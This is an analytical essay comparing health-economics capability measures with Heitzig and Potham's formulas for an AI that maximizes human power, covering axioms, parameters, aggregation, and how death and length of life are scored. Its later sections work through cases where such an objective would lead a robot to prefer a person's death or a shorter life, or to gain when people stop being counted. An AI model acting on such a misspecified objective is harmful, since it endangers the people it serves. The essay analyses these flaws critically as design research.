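They derive this formula from a list of axioms. Some require the score to rise with each capability, to treat goals independently and to ignore goals the person cannot reach. Together with a neutrality axiom, under which only the capabilities matter and not which goals they belong to, these mean that the score must depend on a sum over goals. Another axiom requires that delaying everything equally not change which of two situations ranks higher, which makes each term a power of C. The logarithm comes from requiring that the scores of separate choices add up. Someone who can pick one of eight meals and one of four films has 32 combinations, or 5 bits, which is 3 bits for the meal plus 2 for the film.

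Heitzig and Potham require the exponent ζ (zeta) to be greater than 1 to reward reliability. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), an earlier version of the work, compares a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses. Each toss leads to one of two outcomes, so the person has four possible goals, each with a 50% chance of success. If ζ is 2, the value they favour in the later paper, her power is log₂ (4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits, compared with 1 bit for the certain outcomes. Channel capacity is 1 bit in both cases, because the result still reveals which toss she chose.

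The table gives both scores for a few simple choices, ignoring delay:

| Choice | Channel capacity | Individual power (ζ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight certain outcomes | 3 | 3 |
| Two certain outcomes | 1 | 1 |
| Two coin tosses with four different outcomes | 1 | 0 |
| Two buttons that go to the other floor 10% of the time | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| One certain outcome | 0 | 0 |
| Eight equally likely outcomes, whatever she does | 0 | −3 |

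(The negative value arises because the table counts only the outcomes of the choice. In the full model, every state satisfies at least one possible goal, which keeps individual power from falling below zero.)

Individual power also falls when controls do the wrong thing. If someone swaps the labels on two lift buttons and the passenger trusts the labels, channel capacity stays at 1 bit, but she can no longer reach the floor she wants. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove more generally that a score cannot guarantee that people get what they want if it stays the same when goals and outcomes are mismatched.

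To measure how often such scores disagree when nothing is mismatched, they also generated 1,000 random environments, each with 50 situations in which a person had eight actions and five possible outcomes. Channel capacity had an average rank correlation of 0.58 with a score that orders these situations in the same way as individual power. The two measures are clearly related, but a robot would often prefer different situations depending on which one it used. The disagreement could be larger in realistic settings, because every outcome in the simulation was a possible goal, so there were no useless switches.

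On the ICECAP-A, steps near the bottom of the scale are mostly worth more than steps near the top, but the formula for individual power gives more weight to improvements near the top. With ζ = 2, raising the chance of reaching a goal from 0 to 0.2 adds 0.04 to the sum, whereas raising it from 0.8 to 1 adds 0.36. Other things being equal, a robot would choose to make a fairly reliable wheelchair completely reliable over giving its owner a slim chance of walking. The logarithm, by contrast, gives less weight to each additional option, so a second certain option adds a full bit but a ninth adds only 0.17.

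### Why the robot limits the menu

Because the model includes human error, more options are not always better. Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that decides how many options, k, to offer someone who wants exactly one of them. She is more likely to pick that option than any other, by a factor of e^β, where β measures how reliably she chooses. Her chance of picking the right one is

e^β / (e^β + k − 1),

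which falls as the menu grows. Her individual power is highest when k is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). If β is 3, she is about 20 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any particular alternative, and with ζ = 2 the best menu has about 19 options:

| Options | Chance of picking the one she wants | Individual power | Channel capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 74% | 2.14 | 3.00 |
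| 19 | 53% | 2.40 | 4.25 |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 | 6.64 |

A robot that maximizes channel capacity would keep adding options, because channel capacity is calculated as if people make the best possible use of their actions. Using effective empowerment instead would not prevent this. If a person is equally likely to want each option, she picks every option equally often, and her mistakes count as influence just as much as her successes. Allowing for mistakes leads Heitzig and Potham's robot to ask people to confirm some commands.

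They describe the limit as a way to avoid overwhelming people, but it is loose. At the best menu size in the table, she gets the wrong thing almost half the time. With ζ = 2, the success rate at the best size is close to half whenever menus are long. A higher ζ gives shorter menus. With ζ = 5, the robot would offer about five options and she would choose correctly 83% of the time. The robot also has to estimate β, and a small error can change the best menu size a lot. If it estimates β as 4 instead of 3, the best menu grows from 19 options to about 54.

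### Sharing power among several people

Empowering one person can take options away from someone else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) reports simulations with an assistant, a user and a bystander in 110 layouts that varied the positions of keys and goals. In 106 of them, an assistant that maximized the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's. When the assistant instead maximized the sum of the two people's empowerment, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of those 106 layouts and did not change significantly in the rest. In one layout where people needed a key to reach the goal, the new objective protected the bystander but significantly lowered the user's empowerment and reward, although both people still did better than with a random assistant.

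These are small artificial worlds, so the figure of 106 out of 110 is weak evidence of how often the problem would arise in a home or an office. The results do show that including everyone in the total is not enough to protect them. A plain sum does not account for whether power is shared or concentrated, so a large gain for one person can outweigh another's loss.

Heitzig and Potham use a formula that favours the people with the least power. Present aggregate power is

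P = −log₂ (2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + …),

with one term for each person. A person's term is large when she has little power and shrinks towards zero as she gains more. Suppose ξ (xi) is 1 and two people have 2 bits each. The terms add up to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so P = 1. If one person has 4 bits and the other has none, they add up to 0.0625 + 1 = 1.0625, and P falls to about −0.09. A plain sum would be 4 bits in both cases.

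A larger ξ more strongly protects a person's last bit of power, the choice between two certain outcomes. With ξ = 1, no gain to one other person who also has 1 bit can make up for losing that choice. With ξ = 2, no gains to three such people can, and with ξ = 3, no gains to seven can. Heitzig and Potham concede that this much inequality aversion may seem extreme, but they defend it by appeal to minimal individual rights. The protection is weaker than a right, though, because gains to enough other people can outweigh the loss. With ξ = 1, gains to two people who start with 1 bit are enough if each ends up with more than 2 bits.

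### Time, risk and the choice of action

The last step is to combine P across the future. Long-term power is

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵣ^(u−t) 2^(−ηP))^ρ],

where t is the present, u runs over all the moments from now on, P is aggregate power at moment u, and E is the average over possible futures. For each future, the robot adds up a penalty for every moment, which is larger when people have less power. It then averages over the futures and converts the result into bits, with a minus sign so that higher is better. The whole objective has seven parameters:

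| Parameter | Where it enters | Effect of a larger value |
|---|---|---|
| γₕ | Capability for one goal | Gives more credit for goals that take longer to reach |
| ζ | Individual power | Favours a few reliable goals over many uncertain ones |
| ξ | Across people | Protects the least powerful more |
| γᵣ | Over time | Gives the future more weight |
| η | Over time | Favours a steady level of power over peaks and troughs |
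| ρ | Across possible futures | Favours actions with more certain results |
| βᵣ | Choice of action | Makes the robot pick the highest-scoring action more consistently |

The robot chooses its actions at random, favoring those with higher scores. If βᵣ is 1, it is twice as likely to take an action as one that scores one bit lower. The choice is random because the score almost certainly misses some aspects of power, and a robot that fully maximized the score might sacrifice them.

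The axioms restrict the choice of formula less here than they do for individual power. For both time and risk, they permit formulas that are neutral towards inequality or uncertainty, favour it, or oppose it. Heitzig and Potham choose formulas that oppose it because of the incentives these give the robot. They suggest ρ = 1 mainly because it makes the calculation easier. The ICECAP and CALY-SWE weights come from surveys of the public, whereas these parameters express value judgements that the system's designer would have to make.

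### Three bad options and one good one

Economists had already debated whether counting options measures freedom. In 1990, Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu proposed three conditions for ranking menus by the freedom of choice they offer. Any two menus with a single option offer equal freedom, because neither gives a choice. Two options offer more freedom than either one alone. Adding the same new option to two menus does not change which ranks higher. Pattanaik and Xu proved that the only way to meet all three conditions is to rank menus by their number of options.

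If tea alone ranks equal to coffee alone, then adding juice to both leaves them equal. Repeating the step with other drinks makes all two-drink menus equal, then all three-drink menus, and so on. Since an extra option always helps, longer menus rank above shorter ones.

Sen rejected the result, particularly the idea that all single-option menus offer equal freedom. He thought we cannot judge how much freedom a menu offers without asking how good its options are, and that three bad options are not worth more than one good one. Under Pattanaik and Xu's ranking, a patient leaving hospital who can choose between three squalid care homes has more freedom than one who can only return to her own comfortable house.

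Heitzig and Potham's neutrality axiom also makes the score ignore how good a person's options are. Individual power depends only on how many goals a person can reach and how reliably, so replacing a good goal with a bad one that is equally easy to reach leaves the score unchanged. If each destination is a separate goal, the patient who can choose among three care homes has log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits and the patient who can only go home has 0. A robot designed to raise the second patient's score could add the care homes to her options, which is harmless. But it could also raise her score by replacing the option of going home with the three care homes.

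Heitzig and Potham accept neutrality for the same reason that they avoid lists of fundamental capabilities. To rank or weight goals, the robot would have to understand what they mean to people. It might get this wrong, and a robot with a mistaken view of what is good for patients could do more damage than one with no view.

Neutrality does not remove the need for judgement, because someone still has to draw up the list of goals. If the list has a single goal of living in a care home instead of one for each home, both patients score 0. Heitzig and Potham recognize that some goals come in many more variations than others, which could distort the score or let someone manipulate it. One solution they suggest is to treat every possible state of the world as a goal, but the score then depends on how finely the robot's model divides up the world. In their earlier version, they advised against single-state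 goals, partly because such a list would not work well when the model became more detailed.

They also hope to derive the goals from what language models have learned about what people generally want. This would bring back some of the knowledge of meaning that they hoped to do without, though about people in general rather than a particular patient. Their proposed middle course, in which the robot gives more weight to likelier goals, would bring back more of it. Suppose 97% of patients would want to go home and 1% would want each of the three care homes. The patient who can go home then has a weighted sum of 0.97, and the one with the three care homes has 0.03.

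Such weights would answer Sen's objection when people want what is good for them. They would not help patients who have learned to expect nothing better than a squalid care home, because the weights would reflect those lowered expectations.

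## Where death sits on each scale

The scores described so far are for people who are alive. To compare a service that saves lives with one that improves them, or an action that risks a life with one that restricts it, a measure also needs a score for being dead. The three health measures give the dead a score of 0, and so can the individual power of Heitzig and Potham. They differ in what the 0 means and in how low a living person can score:

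| Measure | What 0 represents | Lowest score for a living person |
|---|---|---|
| QALY | Being dead, as one state of health among others | Often below 0 |
| ICECAP | The lowest answer to every question | 0 |
| CALY-SWE | No time alive | 0.114 |
| Individual power (2026 version) | One goal that already holds, with no others in reach | 0 |

### Health states worse than death

A common way to place an illness between death and full health is the time trade-off, in which survey respondents say how many years in full health would be as good as a longer period in a worse state. Suppose a respondent imagines living for ten years with severe arthritis and then dying. If she thinks seven years in full health would be just as good, the state has a value of 7/10 = 0.7. If she thinks dying immediately would be just as good, its value is 0, the same as being dead. The University of Bristol's guide *Use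 of ICECAP in decision making* explains that the QALY treats death as a health state and values the other states against it.

Some respondents would rather die at once than spend ten years in the state described, and the basic task gives them no way to express this. One solution is to add ten healthy years to the start of the longer life. The respondent then compares ten years in full health followed by ten in the bad state with a life of x years, all in full health. Suppose she would settle for six. She is willing to lose four healthy years to avoid the ten bad ones, so if v is the value of the bad state,

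10 + 10v = 6, which gives v = −0.4.

The lowest possible answer is x = 0, which gives v = −1. This limit reflects the design of the task rather than people's views, because starting with twenty healthy years would lower it to −2.

The number of states below 0 also depends on the method, as two older British value sets show. Paul Dolan's 1997 set is for the original EQ-5D, which has three possible answers to each question. Its worst state has a value of −0.594, and more than a third of all states are negative. Nancy Devlin and colleagues published a value set for England in 2018, using a newer version with five answers and a different form of the task. Its worst state has a value of −0.285, and only about 5% of states are negative. Public attitudes to illness are unlikely to have changed enough between the two surveys to explain the difference.

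A negative value implies that, by the public's standards, a person in that state would be better off dead. Such states often involve severe pain. When an analyst multiplies values by time, each extra year in one of these states lowers the total.

### ICECAP's zero for having no capability

A dead person scores 0 on the ICECAP scale because she can't do or be anything. The University of Bristol guide stresses that this score implies no judgement about whether any life is as bad as death. The values come from best-worst scaling, which doesn't require anyone to compare a life with death.

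The two scores are still equal, whatever the reasoning behind them, so if a woman gives the lowest answer to all five questions, keeping her alive adds nothing to the total unless her capability improves. Meili and colleagues point out that this raises much the same ethical problem as comparing people with low capability to the dead.

The tie arises partly because the ICECAP-A asks about only five capabilities. Someone who gives the lowest answer on all five may still be able to see, talk and remember, while a dead person has no capabilities at all.

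This approach has the advantage of not requiring the public to agree on which lives are worth living. When researchers asked about this, the answers were very hard to convert into a score.

### Asking people whether a life is worth living

In their 2008 study of the ICECAP-O, Flynn and colleagues interviewed people aged 65 and over in their homes. They described 16 lives and asked whether each was at least as good as the person's own. If the person said yes, the researchers assumed that they also preferred that life to immediate death. The researchers could not check this assumption because an ethics committee had concerns about asking people whether they would rather die than go on living. If the person said no, the researchers asked whether that life was "a life worth living".

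Of the 282 people who answered about all 16 lives, 73 (26%) said that at least one was not worth living. Interviewers recorded another 39 (14%) who volunteered that life is always worth living, often because it is God-given. The true number may be higher because interviewers did not ask about this directly. The remaining 60% or so also placed no life below death, but they might have placed one there on another day or if the researchers had described a worse life. The choice of lives seemed to matter, since 30.5% of people who received the survey version with the worst state, 11111, placed some life below death, compared with 20.6% of those who received the version without it.

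Joshua Salomon, and separately Christopher McCabe and colleagues, had proposed using choices like these to find where death belongs on a health scale. Their method relies on random utility theory, which assumes that the value a person sees in each option has a fixed part and a random part. In the standard model, the probability that someone chooses a life L over death D is

P = e^(u(L) − u(D)) / (e^(u(L) − u(D)) + 1),

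where u is the fixed part of the value. If the two values are equal, she chooses life half the time. If life is 3 units better, she chooses it 95% of the time, and if it is 5 units better, 99.3% of the time. The probability gets ever closer to 100% but never reaches it while the difference is finite.

Someone who believes that life is always worth living always chooses life over death. For the model to fit her choices, the difference in value between any life and death has to be infinite. She can still prefer some lives to others, so the lives need finite values, and death must have a value of minus infinity, which no rescaling can move to 0.

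This is a property of the model and doesn't mean that she would accept any sacrifice to stay alive. Flynn and colleagues note that a person who never rates a life as worse than death may still give up some years for better health in a time trade-off. They conclude that researchers who want a scale anchored at death should use tasks that vary both length and quality of life.

In a mixed group of respondents, the model can estimate where death sits on the scale, because some people choose death some of the time. Flynn and colleagues did this for the ICECAP-O, although they stress that the scale was not designed to measure QALYs. They estimated that the worst state, 11111, was 0.993 units above death, and that 22222, the state with the second-lowest answer to every question, was 3.935 units above death, or about four times as far. The units mean little, because a large difference in value and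 very consistent choices have the same effect on the estimates, but this does not affect the ratio between the two distances.

On the ordinary ICECAP-O scale, the worst state, 11111, scores 0 and 22222 scores 0.556. For 22222 to be about four times as far from death as 11111, death must be at about −0.19. If we then rescale so that death is 0 and full capability is still 1, 11111 scores 0.158 and 22222 scores 0.626.

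To test how far these results depended on who was in the sample, the researchers drew new samples of 282 from their own respondents. They varied only the share of people who had placed at least one life below death:

| Share placing a life below death | Score for 11111 | Score for 22222 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.260 | 0.671 |
| 25% | 0.159 | 0.627 |
| 30% | 0.128 | 0.613 |
| 40% | 0.063 | 0.584 |
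| 50% | 0.007 | 0.559 |
| 75% | −0.132 | 0.497 |

Whether the worst state comes out better or worse than death therefore depends mainly on how many people are willing to choose death at all, and much less on how bad those people think the state is. The real share could easily differ between surveys. In McCabe and colleagues' study of health, about a third of people preferred death to the worst state.

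Flynn and colleagues did not ask any time trade-off questions, so they cannot say how closely these scores match the trade-offs their respondents would have made. Their sample was also small and elderly. But the mathematical problem arises in any sample that includes people who would never choose death, and it gives the ICECAP's developers a good reason to keep death out of their value sets.

### CALY-SWE and the one-year minimum

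Meili and colleagues avoided this problem by using the time trade-off, in which respondents exchange years of life and never have to choose death outright. They defined a weight of 0 as no lifetime, so death is the zero point, as in the QALY. But their survey did not let respondents value a life as worse than death.

Each participant valued five states, including the worst. For each state, they chose between ten years in it and a shorter time with full capability, which the survey adjusted until they found the two equally good. Answers had to be whole numbers of years from 1 to 10, so the lowest possible weight was 1/10, or 0.1. A participant who thought ten years with no health, friends, money, work, security or rights were worse than being dead therefore had to give the same answer as one who thought they were worth one year with full capability.

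Many participants gave the minimum answer. It made up 25.4% of answers, not counting a practice question, before the researchers excluded the least consistent respondents. It was especially common for the worst state, but participants also gave it for better ones.

When the researchers modelled the answers literally, the worst state had a weight of 0.216. When they interpreted an answer of 0.1 as "0.1 or less", the weight fell to 0.114. Their basic model also required the weight of the worst state to be at least 0. The design therefore ruled out a negative result both in the answers people could give and in the values the model could produce.

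The second restriction probably had little effect, because the estimate's 95% interval is about 0.10 to 0.13, well above 0. The first is more serious. The final model assumes that answers follow a bell curve around the average, with a standard deviation of 0.302. Under that assumption, about 35% of answers for the worst state would have been below 0 if the survey had allowed it. (Meili and colleagues don't report this figure, which is calculated from the published estimates.) The average would still be just above 0 only because of the assumed shape of the curve. If the people at the minimum had much lower values in mind, the true average could be negative.

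However, some of the answers at the minimum may be unreliable. Participants had no interviewer to guide them, and Meili and colleagues see the frequent use of 0.1 for fairly good states as a sign of poor data. The survey therefore cannot show whether Swedes consider the worst state better or worse than death. The similar figure of 0.158 for the ICECAP-O gives little support to 0.114, because each figure depends heavily on how the researchers obtained it.

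The top of the scale also needed correcting, because one of the models put the best state at 0.608, although the task defines it as 1. The researchers stretched the gains from higher capability until the best state reached 1 and kept the worst state at 0.215. Stretching the whole scale in proportion would have raised the worst state to about 0.35.

Meili and colleagues restricted the answers to keep the survey short and simple, since valuing states worse than death complicates the task. They also say that death may not be a morally acceptable zero point, because very low capability may not have the natural connection with death that severe illness has. Their concern is understandable, since a municipality would have trouble defending a scale on which residents without housing, work or political rights could score lower than the dead.

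### Death under an empowerment objective

Heitzig and Potham do not score death in either version of their work. The closest cases are in the appendices. In the 2025 version, they discuss a switch that destroys the world, which they treat as a loss of human power. They also discuss a pill that puts a person into a permanent coma. The 2026 version mentions life expectancy once, as a possible guide to how much weight the robot should give a person's later power. The scores for death below come from applying their formulas to cases they do not discuss.

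The calculations assume that a person's possible goals concern only her own condition, such as being at home, in hospital or dead, and that each condition belongs to exactly one goal. They also assume that the robot still counts her after she dies. As before, ζ is 2, and there is no discount for delay.

Heitzig and Potham's 2026 version requires every state to satisfy at least one possible goal. A person's current state therefore always contributes 1 to the sum, so her power is at least log₂ 1 = 0. A dead person scores exactly 0, because being dead is the only goal she can satisfy. A living person whose condition can never change also scores 0, so the measure does not distinguish her from someone who is dead. The 2025 version likewise gives 0 bits to a person in a permanent coma, whose one remaining goal is staying alive.

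A person can be powerless without tying with the dead, however. Suppose a prisoner will move to one of two other prisons on the toss of a coin, and nothing she does can affect the result. Her current condition contributes 1 and each of the other prisons contributes 0.5², so her power is

log₂(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 0.58 bits.

The prisoner has no more control over her future than the coma patient, but she scores higher because the formula also counts goals that may come about by luck. Channel capacity, which measures only influence, would give the prisoner, the coma patient and the dead person 0 bits each.

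The tie between coma and death resembles the one on the ICECAP scale but could have more direct consequences. If two health programmes have the same ICECAP score, an analyst can still check how many people died under each, whereas Heitzig and Potham's robot chooses actions by their scores. If nobody else's power were affected, it would be equally likely to keep the coma patient alive or let her die. Any chance of recovery would favour keeping her alive, because the robot also counts the power she might have later.

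In the 2025 version, a living person can score below the dead. Her goals are outcomes that exclude one another, such as where she ends up, and her current condition gets no credit of its own. The prisoner waiting for the coin toss now has a score of

log₂(2 × 0.5²) = −1 bit,

while a dead person, whose outcome is certain, still has 0. A robot that looked only at her present power would prefer her to be dead. Giving her some influence may not be enough to change this. If she can get the prison she wants with probability p, her power is log₂(2p²), which is below 0 unless p is at least about 71%.

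The 2026 rule about goals prevents this result. Heitzig and Potham introduce it as a weak way of staying neutral about what people want, not as a rule about death. They set it aside in an appendix when they argue for ζ = 2, and there a person with no control over which of several goals comes about has negative power again.

The position of death also depends on how the designer defines the goals. If goals can overlap, a dead person may satisfy several at once. For example, if being dead, being out of prison and being free of debt were three separate goals, she would have log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, more than the prisoner has in either version. Goals that concern other people can also raise her score. Suppose one possible goal is for her daughter to graduate, which has an 80% chance of happening after her death. The formula counts that chance even though she can no longer help, so her power is log₂(1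 + 0.8²) = 0.71 bits.

If a designer left out every goal that a dead person could satisfy, the sum over goals would be 0 after death and its logarithm would be minus infinity. The standard choice model has to give death the same value to represent people who think life is always worth living, and that value is no more practical here. Everyone dies eventually, so if the robot looked far enough ahead, every course of action would score minus infinity and the robot would have no basis for choosing between them.

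Removing people from the calculation when they die would be more dangerous. In the earlier example with ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each had an aggregate power of 1. If one of them dies and still counts, with 0 bits, the aggregate falls to −0.32. If the robot stops counting her, the aggregate rises to 2, so the robot would gain from her death. Heitzig and Potham's formulas avoid this by using a fixed set of people, though they expect very large settings to raise questions about population ethics and who counts as human.

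## How length of life is combined with its quality

Once the living and the dead both have scores, an analyst can add the scores up over time. The economists behind the ICECAP measures do this by multiplying:

years of full capability = capability score × years,

where every year after death scores 0. Suppose a woman could live for five years in the state 43211, the University of Birmingham guide's example of a settled life without achievement or enjoyment, which scores 0.513. Alternatively, she could live for three years with full capability. The longer life gives 0.513 × 5 = 2.57 years of full capability and the shorter one gives 1 × 3 = 3, so the shorter life scores higher.

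If a person's capability changes over time, the analyst multiplies the length of each period by its capability score and adds the results, as with QALYs. Researchers running trials measure people only every few months, so they usually join the scores with straight lines and take the area underneath. Someone who rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 over six months has an average score of 0.6 for half a year, or 0.3 years of full capability.

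Because no ICECAP state scores below 0, an extra year of life never lowers the total. Economists usually discount later years, which reduces the value those years add but cannot make it negative. At a discount rate of 3.5% a year, the woman's longer life scores 2.40 and her shorter life 2.90. Discounting slightly increases the shorter life's advantage, because more of the longer life falls in later years.

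The multiplication has a weak basis, though, because the best-worst scaling survey included no questions about length of life. The result of 2.57 therefore does not show that the public would accept 2.57 years of full capability in place of five years in the woman's state. It also depends on death scoring exactly 0. If death scored −0.22, the two lives would tie, and the older people's answers about lives worth living imply a score for death of about −0.19 on the ICECAP-O. CALY-SWE's weights have a stronger basis here because its respondents traded years of life against capability directly.

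Adding up years across a whole life is also difficult because the ICECAP measures use different questions for different ages. Coast (2019), in *Assessing capability in economic evaluation*, argues that analysts can switch between the measures as long as no capability and full capability mean the same on each. Scores between those two points can still differ. A person who gives the second-lowest answer to every question scores 0.441 on the ICECAP-A and 0.556 on the ICECAP-O, so her score could rise on her 65th birthday even if nothing in her life had changed. Coast leaves open whether the switch should depend on age or on something else, such as cognitive ability, and whether it should be gradual.

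### Counting only up to "enough"

Mitchell, Roberts and colleagues (2015) proposed another unit, the year of sufficient capability, in *Assessing sufficient capability*. This is a year lived at a level of capability that society considers good enough, and capability above that level adds nothing. The idea comes from research on poverty, where families below a line count as poor and it makes no difference how far above the line other families are.

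In their method, the analyst chooses an ICECAP state that counts as enough, rescales the scores so that this state has a value of 1, and multiplies the rescaled scores by time. They picked the state themselves, as an illustration. Kinghorn (2019), in *Using deliberative methods to establish a sufficient state of capability well-being*, asked members of the public to choose it.

In eight one-day workshops in the West Midlands of England, 62 participants decided, for each answer on the ICECAP-A, whether society could leave someone in that position without help. They were told that people below the "good enough" level would have priority for publicly funded support and that people at or above it would not be offered any. Nine of the participants later met to settle on a single level and voted six to three for 33333, the second-best answer to every question.

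Their reasons show that they considered more than how much capability a person needs. Some wanted a high level because people who become independent cost the state less later. Others doubted that public services could supply love or enjoyment, or worried that too much help would stop people from helping themselves. One woman feared that a government might use the threshold to justify raising everyone to "a sort of scrape by level" and no further. A richer country, or one with better services, might therefore choose a different level even if its people had the same idea of a good life.

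Only 1.6% of the 3,485 people Kinghorn invited directly attended, and older people and women were overrepresented. But the choice of 33333 was fairly consistent across groups. It matched the most common individual answers of men and women, and of the youngest and oldest participants. Those aged 45 to 64 differed only in accepting a lower level of love and friendship.

On the original scale, 33333 scores 0.849, so the analyst divides by that. The woman in state 43211 has the top answer for stability, which is more than enough, so she gets only the level 3 value of 0.191 for it. Her sufficient capability score is

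(0.191 + 0.189 + 0.084 + 0.021 − 0.003) / 0.849 = 0.57.

Five years in this state count as 2.84 years of sufficient capability. Three years with full capability still count as 3, so the shorter life scores higher, but by much less than before.

If the analyst limited only the total to 1 and not each attribute, the woman would keep the full 0.222 for stability. Five years would then count as 3.02 years of sufficient capability, and the longer life would score higher. Limiting each attribute fits Kinghorn's approach better, because he treats a person as having too little capability if she falls short on any one attribute. Feeling extremely settled should therefore not make up for a lack of enjoyment.

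The two units give different credit for the same one-year benefit:

| Benefit to one person | Years of full capability | Years of sufficient capability |
|---|---|---|
| From 11111 to 22222 for a year | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| From 22222 to 33333 for a year | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| From 33333 to 44444 for a year | 0.15 | 0 |
| An extra year of life at 33333 | 0.85 | 1 |
| An extra year of life at 44444 | 1 | 1 |

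The threshold limits the credit for quality of life, but not the number of years that can count. A service that improves the life of someone already at or above the threshold gets no credit, while one that keeps her alive for another year gets as much credit as it could for anyone.

### What a year is worth

To decide whether a service is worth its cost, an official also needs to know how much to pay for each unit of benefit. Kinghorn and Afentou (2021), in *Eliciting a monetary threshold for a year of sufficient capability*, asked 69 people in six workshops how much extra tax they would pay, and how much a local authority should spend from its existing budget, for an improvement equal to one year of sufficient capability. A final workshop settled on £33,500 and gave a range of £33,500 to £36,150 for a year of full capability.

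These two values are closer than the ICECAP-A value set implies. On that set, a year at 33333 is worth 0.849 of a year of full capability, so a value of £33,500 for the first would imply about £39,500 for the second. The participants therefore seem to have thought that capability above "enough" deserves less public money than the value set implies, and perhaps none. But the organizers had already told them that an earlier group had set a sufficient level, which may have influenced their answers.

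£33,500 is slightly above the range of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY that NICE used at the time. The University of Bristol guide warns against treating the units as equivalent, because their scales have different end points. Estimates also depend heavily on the method. According to Kinghorn and Afentou, the earlier study *Estimating the monetary value of health and capability well-being* put a year of full capability at £66,597, valuing capability through its relation to people's well-being.

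### Maximizing capability or securing enough of it

Mitchell, Roberts and colleagues (2016) point out in *Applying the Capability Approach in Health Economic Evaluations* that health economists moved from maximizing utility to maximizing health. Health economists could also maximize capability, by aiming for the most years of full capability. In an editorial, *Should the capability approach be applied in health economics?*, Coast, Smith and Lorgelly (2008) questioned maximizing capability and suggested that researchers also consider equalizing it or guaranteeing a "decent minimum".

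Other users of the capability approach seem to share their doubts. The University of Bristol guide cites a review of the approach's applications to health, in which most studies aimed for less than the maximum that people could attain.

Kinghorn draws on the philosophers Lasse Nielsen and David Axelsen, who divide the case for sufficiency into two claims: that bringing people up to the threshold is especially important, and that inequalities above it do not matter. Many people who accept the first claim would reject the second. The ICECAP's value set gives them some support, because the public placed some value on moving from 33333 to 44444. An analyst could respect both views by giving gains above the threshold a reduced weight instead of none.

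A defender of the threshold can reply that it reflects what people think the state owes to others, while the value set reflects which features of a life they consider better. A person can want complete independence for herself without believing that taxpayers should provide it.

In practice, securing enough is closer to maximizing than it sounds, because analysts still add up the years of sufficient capability. Raising ten people from 11111 to 33333 for a year produces 10 such years. So does raising 100 people from 33332 to 33333, which improves only their enjoyment, by one level. An official who compared totals would be indifferent between the two programmes, even though the ten people start with no capability and the hundred already have almost enough. Giving priority to the worst off would require an additional rule.

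Goranitis, Coast and colleagues (2017) used both units in *Maximizing Health or Sufficient Capability in Economic Evaluation*, a study of treatment for drug addiction. According to the review *Capability instruments in economic evaluations of health-related interventions*, the benefit was larger when measured in full capability than in sufficient capability, and larger in either than in QALYs. Rescaling for sufficient capability enlarges every gain below the threshold, so this order suggests that a good part of the benefit went to people who already had enough of the attribute that improved.

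*Capability instruments in economic evaluations of health-related interventions* found ten evaluations that used a capability questionnaire, all as a secondary measure. In most comparisons it would be safer to report both capability and health than only one, because they can change in opposite directions. In a study of foot ulcers in people with diabetes, QALYs fell while capability rose, and the reverse happened in a study of older people whose health was declining.

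Official bodies give capability a similar supporting role. The University of Bristol guide reports that NICE's social care guidelines allow evaluators to use the ICECAP measures, and that the UK's Social Care Institute for Excellence discusses them as one way to value outcomes. The Dutch national care institute recommends the ICECAP alongside the EQ-5D for long-term care, according to Proud and colleagues. Researchers have also begun to apply Kinghorn's threshold. *Assessing a facilitated social network intervention for health outcomes*, a trial of help for lonely and isolated people, used QALYs for its main economic analysis and calculated years of full capability and years of sufficient capability as a secondary outcome.

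### When a longer life lowers the score

Heitzig and Potham's formula for long-term power, L, also adds up a person's situation over time. But it adds penalties for lacking power instead of benefits, so a smaller total penalty means a higher score.

An example with one person shows the consequences for length of life most easily. The figures below are calculated from the formula and are not reported by Heitzig and Potham. The robot's discount factor is 0.9, and the parameters ξ, η and ρ are all 1. The penalty for a moment is then 2^(−I), where I is the person's individual power in bits. The penalty is 0.125 when she has 3 bits (she can bring about any one of eight outcomes with certainty) and 1 when she has 0 bits.

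Suppose she lives for two steps of the model, with 3 bits at each. The penalties add up to 0.125 + 0.9 × 0.125 = 0.2375, so L = −log₂ 0.2375 = 2.07. If she lives for a third step, again with 3 bits, the total penalty grows by 0.81 × 0.125 = 0.10, and L falls to 1.56. The robot would therefore prefer the shorter life, even though the longer one is the same except for an extra good step.

That comparison stops at her last living step and gives death no penalty at all. A designer could instead count death once, as a final state with 0 bits, or keep counting it at every later step. With a horizon of ten steps, the three methods give:

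| How the model records death | L for two living steps | L for three living steps | Robot prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 2.07 | 1.56 | Shorter life |
| Once, as a final state | −0.07 | −0.09 | Shorter life |
| At every step up to the tenth | −2.28 | −2.05 | Longer life |

If the model ends when the person dies, the formula counts death once. An extra step of life then adds a penalty of 0.125 but postpones the penalty of 1 for death by one step, which reduces that penalty by 10%, or 0.1. The added penalty is larger than the reduction, so the longer life scores worse. With 4 bits, the added penalty would be only 0.0625, and the longer life would score better.

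In general, an extra step improves the score only if she has more than ten goals that she can be certain of reaching. If the discount factor is 0.99, postponing death saves only 1%, so she needs more than a hundred. A robot that gives more weight to the future would therefore be less willing to prolong her life, the opposite of what one would expect.

The problem comes from an axiom that Heitzig and Potham call "disempowerment focus", under which adding a final state where everyone has infinite power leaves the long-term score unchanged. Because the score rises with power, adding a final state where anyone has less than infinite power lowers it. Every real moment therefore counts as a loss, whereas in years of full capability a moment that scores 0 is neutral and any higher score is a gain.

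Heitzig and Potham chose this approach because they worry mainly about people losing power and do not want gains to the very powerful to hide those losses. It works well when the robot compares futures of equal length, but fails when an action changes the number of moments counted.

One alternative is a plain discounted sum of aggregate power, which Heitzig and Potham's axioms for time also permit. For one person with 3 bits, two steps score 5.7 and three score 8.13, so the longer life ranks higher however the model records death. This doesn't work for larger groups, because aggregate power falls as the number of people rises. Nine people with 3 bits each already have an aggregate below 0, so each further step of their lives would lower the sum, and a model that ended sooner would score higher. The plain sum also loses the preference for a steady level of power over time.

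### The same problem across people

Heitzig and Potham apply an equivalent axiom to people. Under this axiom, adding a person to the population lowers aggregate power unless that person has infinite power, and removing anyone with finite power raises it.

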